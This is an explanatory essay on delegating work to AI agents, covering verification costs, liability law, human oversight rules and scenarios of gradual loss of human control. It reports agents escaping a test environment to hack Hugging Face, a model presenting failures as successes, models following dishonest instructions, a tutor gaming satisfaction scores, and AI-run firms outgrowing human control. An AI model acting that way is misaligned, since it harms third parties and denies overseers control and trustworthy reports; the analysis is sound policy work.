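*H* is the complexity of the task, or how much information an agent needs to do it correctly. *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge, and *P* is private knowledge, such as a company's records of how it handled unusual cases. Computing power and knowledge are growing, so this cost keeps falling.

The cost of having a person check the result is

*c*ₕ = *w* × *t* / *S*.

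Here *w* is an expert's wage and *t* is how long it takes for the result to become known, which is milliseconds for a program that won't run and years for an investment in a startup. *S* is the expert's experience, which helps them foresee problems. At the same wage, a reviewer with twice the experience checks the work for half the cost. But if that reviewer charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more than it would with the less experienced reviewer.

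A firm automates a task when the cost of using an agent, *c*ₐ, is less than what it would pay a person. It checks the result when the cost of checking, *c*ₕ, is less than *B*, the most it will spend on checking. Work falls into four kinds, depending on which of these conditions hold.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone, such as code with good tests | Runaway risk zone, such as long-term contracts |
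| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone, such as fixing a leaking tap | Pure tacit zone, such as winning a customer's trust |

In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk for a California state senator's town hall, Jane Wu (2026) divides work by whether people can measure it. The older division was between routine work and everything else. Under Wu's division, a long education protects workers less if a computer can score the results of their work.

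Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply, *m*ₐ, and the share that people can afford to check, *m*ₕ, the measurability gap:

Δ*m* = *m*ₐ − *m*ₕ.

The paper predicts that the gap between how many tasks agents can do and how many people can afford to check will widen, because computing power can grow much faster than human experience. The size of this gap can be misleading, though. If agents can do five tasks out of ten and people can afford to check five, the gap is zero, but the two sets of five may not overlap, in which case nobody checks the agents' work. The paper acknowledges this and also gives the share of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which is a better measure of risk.

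Some of the unchecked work will look good and be bad. An example in the paper is a tutoring program that earns high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. The amount of such work is

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *v*)*L*,

where *L* is the total work agents do, *v* is the share of it that people can afford to check, and *τ* (between 0 and 1) is how well the agents' aims match what people want. Suppose agents do 1,000 jobs, people check 600, and *τ* is 0.9. Then 40 bad jobs get through. If agents do 10,000 jobs and people still check 600, the number rises to 940. The work has grown tenfold and the hidden failures more than twentyfold.

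Automation may also reduce the supply of people who can check. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at

*S* = (*T* + *R*) / *d*,

where *T* is the time people spend each year doing the work, *R* is the time they spend practicing in simulations, and *d* is the fraction of their experience that fades each year. If agents take over 80% of the hands-on work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually falls by 80% and checking costs five times as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues cite a study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 16%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. That suggests fewer beginners are getting practice, but it doesn't show that reviewers have become worse. The experts who remain also help to automate their own work, because developers can train agents on their corrections.

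### When does a firm skip the check?

Suppose the veterinary-software firm signs a slightly different contract with each clinic. A lawyer charges $600 to write one, and an agent does it for $5. About 2% of the agent's contracts have a serious flaw, and each flaw eventually does $20,000 of damage. A lawyer will review the agent's draft for $300 and catch nine flaws in ten.

| | Cost if the firm bears all the damage | Cost if the firm bears half |
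|---|---|---|
| Agent writes, nobody checks | $405 | $205 |
| Agent writes, lawyer reviews | $345 | $325 |
| Lawyer writes (assuming no flaws) | $600 | $600 |

The firm never hires the lawyer to write the contract, but may still hire the lawyer to check it. A review prevents expected damage of 0.9 × 0.02 × $20,000, or $360. If the firm bears a share *f* of the damage, the review is worth $360 × *f* to it, which is its budget *B*. So the firm skips the $300 review whenever it bears less than five sixths of the damage. If it bears half, skipping the review leaves it $120 better off per contract on average, but leaves the firm and the clinic together $60 worse off.

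The problem is worse for rare disasters. Suppose one contract in 1,000 has a flaw that does $2 million of damage, and the firm has only $100,000 to lose. A review is worth $1,800 to society but only $90 to the firm. Catalini and colleagues regard this as the main market failure in an agent economy, and expect firms to spend more on checking only if they must pay for more of the harm. MIT Sloan, the business school where Catalini works, describes a similar result in software, where code that nobody has time to review often ships anyway.

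However, skipping the review is sometimes the right choice. If the agent in the first example improves until only 1% of its contracts have a flaw, the total cost to everyone is $205 for an unreviewed contract and $325 for a reviewed one. The review then wastes money even if the firm bears all the damage.

### Does checking have to take a person's time?

The theory depends on verification continuing to require human time. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check from verification to ordinary agent work once a computer can do it. The theory's practical importance therefore depends on how much checking computers still can't do.

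For some work, people have very little left to check. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step, however long the proof is. A person only has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they meant. Automated tests do part of the same job for software. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification" and include protein-folding predictions, since people can confirm the answer without understanding how the AI found it.

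In other work, faults show up only after the damage is done. Doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women before anyone knew that it caused birth defects, and banks sold complex mortgage investments for years before the crash of 2008. A faster computer wouldn't have shortened those waits by much. Similarly, if an agent writes a company's strategy, the company can report good quarterly figures long before anyone knows whether the strategy was right.

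But the formula for *c*ₕ counts waiting time as if it were work. If a flaw in a contract takes five years to appear, the formula multiplies the lawyer's wage by those five years, although the review takes only an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating the reviewer as liable for the whole period. Carrying that risk is a real cost, but an insurer can spread it over thousands of contracts, and it doesn't take up five years of anyone's time.

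People can also check a sample. If an agent processes 10,000 invoices and an accountant finds no errors in 500 chosen at random, the error rate is very probably below 0.6%. A sample of 500 would be enough to show the same for a million invoices. But sampling doesn't find the mistakes outside the sample, and it is poor at detecting rare ones. If one invoice in 1,000 contains a disastrous error, a sample of 500 will include none of those invoices about 61% of the time.

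AI that checks AI is the strongest challenge to the assumption. In Anthropic's study of auto mode, a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI checking will become very cheap, but warn that it can create false confidence, because a checker that resembles the agent is likely to accept the agent's mistakes.

How much that matters depends on the stakes. Suppose an AI reviewer costs $1 per contract in the first example, where 2% of the drafts have a $20,000 flaw. If it catches more than one in six flaws, adding the lawyer's review is not worth $300, even to a firm that bears all the damage. An AI reviewer with serious blind spots could meet that standard. If each flaw did $200,000 of damage, the AI would have to catch more than 11 in 12 before the firm could sensibly drop the lawyer. A firm risks assuming its AI reviewer is that good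 without having tested it on the flaws the agent tends to make.

### Experts with agents for staff

People may also stay involved because they can solve problems that agents can't. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models a firm as a hierarchy in which less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the hard cases to an expert.

Each person has a level of knowledge *z*, the share of problems they can solve alone. When a worker gets stuck, the expert spends a fraction *h* of their working time on the question, whether or not they know the answer. One expert can therefore support

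*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. Suppose the workers solve 60% of their problems and each question takes a quarter of the expert's time. Then the expert can support ten workers, who have four questions between them. If the expert can solve 90% of problems, the team completes nine jobs out of ten. The same 11 people working separately would complete 6.9.

Now suppose firms can rent AI agents that also solve 60% of problems and can work alone. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more computing power than people can use, so some agents work without human help. Competition sets an agent's rent at what it produces alone, or 0.6 of a job. The expert can rent ten agents, complete nine jobs, pay six in rent and keep three. That is more than three times the 0.9 the expert could earn alone. A person who solves 60% of problems earns 0.6, the same as an agent.

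A person who can solve only 20% of problems can raise their output to 0.6 by using an agent as an adviser. They need a fifth of the agent's time, which costs 0.12, so they keep 0.48. If AI can only give advice, because of its limits or the law, idle agents have no other use, so their rent falls to zero and the person keeps the full 0.6. The expert does worse in this case, because there are no AI workers to rent and human workers can get free advice from AI.

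| What the AI can do | Who gains | How people's work changes |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone, with the knowledge of a typical worker | The most knowledgeable gain and the least knowledgeable lose | The best workers become advisers |
| Work alone, with the knowledge of a typical expert | Both the most and the least knowledgeable gain | The weakest experts return to routine work |
| Only give advice | Mainly the least knowledgeable | Workers rely on AI for harder problems |

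In the first case, the least knowledgeable workers lose out because agents compete with them for routine work and the best experts leave to supervise agents. In a December 2024 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs also found that firms become smaller and less productive in this case, but larger and more productive when the AI knows as much as an expert. Total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a government that limits AI to giving advice would reduce both inequality and output.

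The model could explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. Experiments with AI assistants often find that weaker workers gain the most, while other studies find that firms use AI to complement skilled staff and replace less skilled staff. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the experiments involve AI that only advises, while the firms use AI that can do some of the work alone.

The model's results may be too optimistic because it assumes that work never runs out, so nobody becomes unemployed, and that workers who can't solve a problem always know it and ask for help. In practice, agents sometimes present a failure as a success, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch AI's test. If the expert had to check every job the agents did, and each check took a quarter of the expert's time, as a request for help does in the model, the expert could supervise only four agents instead of ten. After rent, the expert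 would keep 1.2 instead of 3, not much more than the 0.9 they could earn without any agents.

### Who monitors the monitor?

A firm that pays someone to check work also needs to know that the checker is doing the job. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz studied this problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), using examples such as two people loading heavy cargo onto a truck, where nobody can tell from the result how much each contributed.

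Suppose four movers share their profits equally. One of them can slack off, which is worth $40 to him and costs the team $100. His share of the loss is only $25, so he slacks off, and the others have the same reason to. The team would be better off with a monitor who can dismiss people. But the monitor could slack off too, and hiring a second monitor creates the same problem again. Alchian and Demsetz's answer is to let the monitor keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, which in their theory makes the monitor the owner of the firm. Every $100 the team loses to slacking then costs the monitor $100.

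Software can't take the owner's role, because a share of the profits gives it no reason to be careful. Someone else has to have money at stake in how well it monitors. Candidates include the owner of the firm that uses the software and the software's developer. The owner loses money when the software fails, but may have no idea how good it is. The developer knows much more about its weaknesses, but collects the same subscription whether or not the software misses something, and may also sell the agent being monitored. A refund for every failure would give the developer a better incentive.

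The third candidate is an insurer. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guaranteed results and pay the customer when an agent fails. Such a company keeps the fees left after paying claims, so it is in the same position as Alchian and Demsetz's owner. It could also learn from failures at many firms. But if thousands of customers use copies of the same agent, their claims may arrive at once, so only a company with a lot of capital could safely offer the guarantee. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a few large firms to dominate this business.

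None of these arrangements requires a person to approve each action. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may be better than people at monitoring other agents, because agents can act too fast or in ways too complicated for a person to follow. They also describe a model of who should make the final decision when several reviewers handle the same work in turn. In that model, the last reviewer should be the one with the highest chance of correcting an error divided by the chance of introducing one.

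Suppose a fifth of an agent's drafts contain an error. A person corrects 60% of the errors but spoils 5% of the good drafts, while an AI reviewer corrects 40% and spoils 2%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the person a score of 12 and the AI a score of 20. If both review every draft, 9.8% end up wrong when the person goes last, compared with 9.0% when the AI does. Hadfield and Koh expect people to have the better score for now, but they don't think this is inevitable. They cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than any combination of AI and people.

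### What a market of agents would need

Owners and insurers can price a risk only if they know whom they are dealing with. The institutions that identify people are so old that we rarely think about them. Hadfield and Koh trace legal surnames to the Qin dynasty in China, which imposed them so it could tax people. In ancient Athens, a man had to register as a citizen before he could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Companies still have to register before they can sue or be sued.

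AI agents have no comparable system. A supplier that receives an order from an agent may not know who is behind the agent or whether it cheated another supplier yesterday. Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring each agent to have a registered person or company behind it, though the law would still need to define what that person or company is responsible for.

Records of past behavior would help suppliers avoid bad agents, but a permanent blacklist could exclude an agent for one accidental breach of contract. Customers might also mostly choose the few agents with long, favorable records, leaving newcomers no way to prove themselves. Agents may be able to erase or falsify their records, too. Designers have to decide which entries should be impossible to change and whether one agent may sell its reputation to another.

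Agents that keep their contracts can still harm customers. In experiments, pricing algorithms that weren't told to cooperate learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of the same problem at German gas stations after 2017. One of their proposals is to license agents for particular fields, such as law or finance, the way governments license professionals. Regulators would need much more information than they usually get. They can test a finished car without seeing the factory, but to evaluate a large AI model they also need to know about its data and training, which developers keep secret.

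Perrier (2026) proves in *Post-AGI Economies* that a competitive market with AI delegates can still be efficient, but one of the conditions is that each principal bears the cost of any difference between the agent's goals and their own.

### When is it rational to delegate?

Someone still has to decide which work to hand over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) models this as a choice the principal makes while unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and what opportunities it has that the principal doesn't (its reach).

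Handing over every possible decision requires a degree of trust that hardly anyone has in a colleague. Even if the agent has the same values, the principal must be ready to accept its estimates completely. For example, if the principal learns that the agent expects a sale to bring in at least $10,000, the principal must then expect at least $10,000 too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when values may differ, the principal must also agree with the agent's ranking of every pair of options after learning what it believes and wants.

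Handing over a limited set of decisions requires much less. Suppose an overcautious forecaster says the chance of rain is 60% on days when it always rains and 40% on days when it never does. Someone who knows nothing about the weather should let this forecaster place all their bets on rain, at any odds. The forecaster will still turn down some good bets, such as paying 90 cents to win a dollar on a day when rain is certain, but will never do worse than the person would alone.

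The range of available options can matter even more than accuracy. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open any of three boxes, while Bob can open those and two more. Each box contains one of several possible gains or losses.

| Box | Possible contents | Average | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
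| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

Each of them faces one of their boxes at random and leaves it closed if they expect a loss. Alice makes 0.67 on average and Bob makes 1.90, so she should let him choose for her if his fee is less than 1.23. Herrmann and colleagues compare the two with a score that adds up the losses from wrong decisions and subtracts the gains from right ones. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, where lower is better. The difference of 1.46 is larger than 1.23 because the score also counts gains they missed by leaving a box closed, so delegation looks slightly better by this score than by the money they make.

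Greater reach can also make things worse, since Bob might have access to boxes that contain only losses. Nor does greater reach always make up for a poor understanding of what someone wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of matchmaking in which an AI copy of each person can search an unlimited number of other people's copies, but represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When enough qualities matter in a match, people do better by meeting two candidates themselves.

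To use the framework, the owner of the veterinary-software firm would need to know how often an agent errs, what goals it actually pursues and which situations it will face. She could estimate its error rate by testing it on 50 past purchasing decisions whose results she knows. But that test wouldn't show how it would handle opportunities she has never had, and those may be the main reason to use it.

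## Who answers for what an agent does, and what must a person still decide?

Testing an agent on 50 past purchases would show the owner of the veterinary-software firm how often it makes mistakes, but not who pays for them. If she tells the agent to order 50,000 text messages and it orders five million, the supplier can't sue the agent, because only a person in the legal sense can be a defendant, own property or owe a debt. The law recognizes human beings (natural persons) and organizations such as companies (legal persons). Software doesn't count as either in the United States, the EU or the UK.

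Legislators could make AI agents legal persons, as they have done with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed such a law. Utah and Idaho have since ruled out legal personhood for AI. An agent with legal status but no assets could be held liable for a loss and be unable to compensate anyone for it.

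### Is the owner bound by her agent's deal?

In the US, a person who uses an AI agent is probably responsible for what it does. Every state except New York has adopted a version of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for business done by computer, written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person's review. Its list of "persons" includes individuals, companies, trusts and public bodies, but not software. In their comments, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool and write that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

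The West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction*, one state's version of the relevant section, allows two agents to make a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Federal law is more cautious. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That leaves open when an action is attributable, which is what the two sides would dispute after an agent ran out of control.

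The owner's best chance of getting out of the order is the ordinary law of mistake. A court might release her if the supplier had reason to know that the order was an error, as it might when a five-person firm orders a hundred times its usual amount. A spending limit helps her most if the supplier can see it, as with the signed mandates in Google's payment protocol. The uniform act's special rule for errors protects an individual who presses the wrong key while dealing with someone else's machine, but not the owner of a machine that errs.

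Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he took the airline to a Canadian tribunal (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him.

After a fault at a digital-currency exchange in 2017, a trading program sold currency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange canceled the trades. Singapore's highest court ruled in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) that the exchange had no right to cancel them. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program. That test makes sense for a program with fixed rules, but courts may need a different one for AI agents, because the developer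 of a language model has no particular deal in mind when training it.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are registered, requires every company director to be human. Germany has the same rule for the management boards of its stock corporations, and the UK requires at least one human director. An agent can prepare everything a Delaware board reads, but it can't vote on decisions that need the board's approval, such as a merger. The directors must also inform themselves before they vote. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company based on a 20-minute talk, with no documents to study. Delaware responded by letting companies exempt their directors from paying damages for that kind of carelessness.

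EU law also protects people affected by automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are an automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

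Hiring is therefore risky to hand over completely in the EU, though Andon Labs' agent Mona recruited baristas in Stockholm. Article 22 may not apply if a person makes the final choice, but according to EU regulators' guidance, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token signature isn't enough. The EU's highest court went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though someone at the lender formally decides.

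Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring and credit, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

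These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

These rules would not normally stop the veterinary-software firm from letting an agent write code or buy text messages by itself. For most delegated work, the law holds a person or company responsible for the result but does not require anyone to approve the action.

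### California's case against OpenAI

Contract law works reasonably well when an agent makes a bad deal, because the two sides chose to do business. It doesn't help an outsider whom an agent harms. In November 2026 California brought a prominent test of who is responsible when that happens.

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint calls the episode "OpenAI's attack", attributing the agents' actions to the company even though nobody there ordered them.

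California is suing OpenAI on two old kinds of claim. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, violating the state's law against unfair business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers so many people that it amounts to a public nuisance, a term that also covers hazards such as a polluting factory. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties.

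Much depends on whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. California calls it "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively, removed safeguards from them for testing, and in the preceding weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

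OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The first point could help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it could also help California, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

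Bonta filed the suit on November 16 and repeated in a newsletter on November 22 that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). There had been no ruling by early December. OpenAI was running its own models, so it was both the developer and the user, and even a clear win for California would not settle the common situation in which a customer runs the agent. If a customer's agent broke into someone else's computers, a court would still have to decide how much of the blame belonged to the developer and how much to the customer.

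### Should developers pay for what they didn't intend?

The SAFE AI Act, a proposed federal law, would place more of that responsibility on developers by making them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose the veterinary-software firm asks an agent to check some phone numbers, and the agent breaks into a telephone company's database to do it. Under ordinary negligence law, the telephone company would have to show that the firm or the developer had been careless. Under the draft, it could presumably recover its losses from the developer because neither the firm nor the developer intended the break-in.

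A sound reason for this rule is that the developer knows most about the model's weaknesses and can fix them for every customer at once, whereas an outsider can do little to avoid the harm. The opposing argument is that the customer chooses the task and the permissions. If the developer always paid, a customer would have less reason to keep passwords away from an agent that didn't need them. A court could divide the loss, but it would need good records of what each side had done.

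The proposal is still far from becoming law. Three House members released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In early December, the proposal was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The draft would also let a government agency require AI companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research.

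Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October on another proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The EU, by contrast, has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after the recent incidents, including liability for harm that agents do during testing. A revised EU directive on defective products counts software as a product and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that anyone was careless. But companies can't claim under it, so it wouldn't help a business in Hugging Face's position.

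### Setting a goal and not asking how

All these rules become harder to apply when a person benefits from an agent's misconduct without asking for it. Suppose the owner tells her purchasing agent to cut the price of text messages by a third, and it succeeds by inventing a cheaper offer from a rival supplier. She never told it to lie, though she may have preferred not to know how it would get the discount.

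In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people use machines this way. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the main task. Participants see the result of a die roll, report it, and are paid more for reporting higher numbers. An honest participant would report 3.5 on average, and one who always reported a six would earn about 70% more.

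Some participants reported the die rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". They could choose training data from an earlier player who had been honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest. Or they could choose a point on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" and let the machine decide what to report.

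| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Without a machine | 95% |
| By writing rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | about half |
| By setting a goal | 12–16% |

Someone who moves a slider toward profit gets the same result as someone who writes a rule, but without having to spell out the lie. The figures don't show how many managers would cheat, because in this game lying was the only way to earn more. In a real business an agent can also raise profits honestly, and its owner may sincerely expect it to. A court would therefore find it hard to tell whether an owner who asked for profit did so innocently or to avoid explicitly asking for a lie.

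Delegating to a person differs partly because the person may refuse. In further studies, participants wrote instructions for both a human and a language model. Human agents carried out fully dishonest requests in the die game 42% of the time, although they could earn a bonus for complying. GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models in these studies are now well out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often.

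The most effective safeguard was a user instruction that explicitly banned cheating in that particular task. This is useful for an honest owner who hadn't considered how her agent might reach a target, but an owner who would rather not know how the agent reaches it has no reason to write one.

### Does a signature mean anyone is in charge?

One way to assign responsibility is to make a named person sign for what an agent does. Critics argue that the signer often has no real control and is there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

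Her phrase fits what happened after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although it had cut the crew from two people to one and turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had made the driver the main safeguard, and people watching a machine tend to stop paying attention when they rarely have to intervene. Much the same happens to people who approve a coding agent's commands all day.

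Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a formal human check can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. A government agency might have to justify an unreliable program much more thoroughly if it couldn't promise that an official would review each decision.

The best argument for requiring a signature is that it gives the signer a reason to insist on good checks, even if they never catch individual mistakes themselves. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company have had to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for willfully certifying a false one. Nobody expects them to recheck millions of transactions, but the threat of prison gives them a reason to pay for good accountants and internal checks before they sign. In the same way, an executive who had to sign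 for an agent might insist on better tests or refuse to give it access to customers' bank details, whereas if nobody had to sign, everyone involved could assume that the decision was someone else's.

Whether a signature is real oversight depends mostly on the signer's power over the system. A chief executive can change how the company keeps its accounts, but Uber's safety driver couldn't put a second crew member back in the car. A bank clerk who has to sign 200 loan recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the clerk approves nearly all of them and can't change the software, the signature mainly protects the manager who chose the software. That manager should sign for the system instead, and the bank should still be liable to its customers whoever signs.

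Even people with full control over what they sign don't always check it. US federal courts require a lawyer to sign every document filed for a client, and in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The fine was widely reported, yet invented cases have since turned up in hundreds of other filings. The signature requirement lets courts punish a lawyer for these mistakes, but a program that looked up every citation before the lawyer signed would probably prevent more of them.

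## Would this be a decisive shift?

Signatures and liability rules work only while people run the courts and governments that enforce them. Some researchers fear that handing enough work to agents would eventually weaken people's control of those institutions. Others compare AI to electricity, which transformed most jobs over several decades and left people in charge. The two sides disagree partly because they define a decisive shift differently.

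### Five meanings of "decisive"

| What would have changed | What it would look like for the veterinary-software firm |
|---|---|
| Agents produce most of the output | Agents write nearly all the code, and a person reads it before release |
| Agents also do the checking | Another agent approves the code, and people hear about it only when something breaks |
| People can't take the work back | Nobody at the firm, and nobody it could hire, can maintain the program without agents |
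| Agents produce mainly for other agents | The firm's main customers are companies that agents run |
| People lose the influence that came from being needed | Staff and clinics object to a decision, and the firm can ignore them because it depends on neither |

A change can be decisive in some of these ways and not in others. For example, machines do most of the physical farm work in rich countries, and those countries could no longer grow enough food by hand, but their farms still grow food for people.

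Agents already write most of the code at some software companies and do much of the checking. The dispute is mainly over whether the other three changes would follow, and whether the same would happen in the rest of the economy.

### Companies that need only each other

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one way this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Soon it can do most of a manager's job, so companies let it run their staff directly, and those that don't start to fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster than people can, so they increasingly deal with one another. Together they supply materials, put up buildings, run utilities and use robots to make almost anything. Eventually this group, which Critch calls a "production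 web", can keep going without outside companies.

At first people benefit, because goods are cheap and the workers who lose their jobs get generous payoffs. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records they can follow. Even the companies' human directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Antitrust law doesn't help, because it focuses on harm to consumers and prices are low. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

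Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, so stricter countries relax their own rules or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competition drives events, whoever moves first. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if one person wanders off for a while. Making each agent safe would therefore not be enough, and people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

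The three versions of this story shouldn't be counted as three separate pieces of evidence. The most doubtful step is that the companies stop working for their owners. If every agent did what its company's owners wanted, the profits would go to those owners, who would spend them on things people want. The story therefore requires something to break that link.

People could lose control gradually. Suppose the owner of a veterinary-software firm meets every week with the AI agent that manages it to review its decisions. Her competitors hold fewer meetings and close deals sooner, so she switches to once a month, then once a quarter. Each time, the agent makes a few more choices she would have made differently, but none is bad enough to make her return to more frequent meetings. Her competitors may all wish everyone would slow down, but none of them wants to slow down first.

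### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and shopping, but they also have influence simply because others need them. A bus company has to listen to drivers who can strike. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and healthy, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

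The first of the argument's three steps is that competition rewards delegation. A company whose agents can choose suppliers and investments in seconds has an advantage over one that waits for a manager. Copying an agent takes only computing power and avoids the years needed to train a specialist. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. If people expect agents to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, which makes the handover harder to avoid.

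As AI agents take over work from people, institutions come to need people less. For more than a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labor, and household spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so the economy consists largely of people working for other people. Earlier machines hardly changed labor's share because each took over a narrow set of tasks and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may be able to do the new tasks too. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might resemble some oil states, which don't depend on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

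Norway has remained a democracy through decades of oil wealth, so this isn't inevitable. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and most adults there still work and pay tax.

Finally, losses of influence in different areas reinforce each other. If the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would come to depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. The companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even culture might stop protecting people. Ideas that badly harm their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI agents could keep such ideas going among themselves.

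Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably but direct less and less of the economy. In their more extreme outcome, people can't afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

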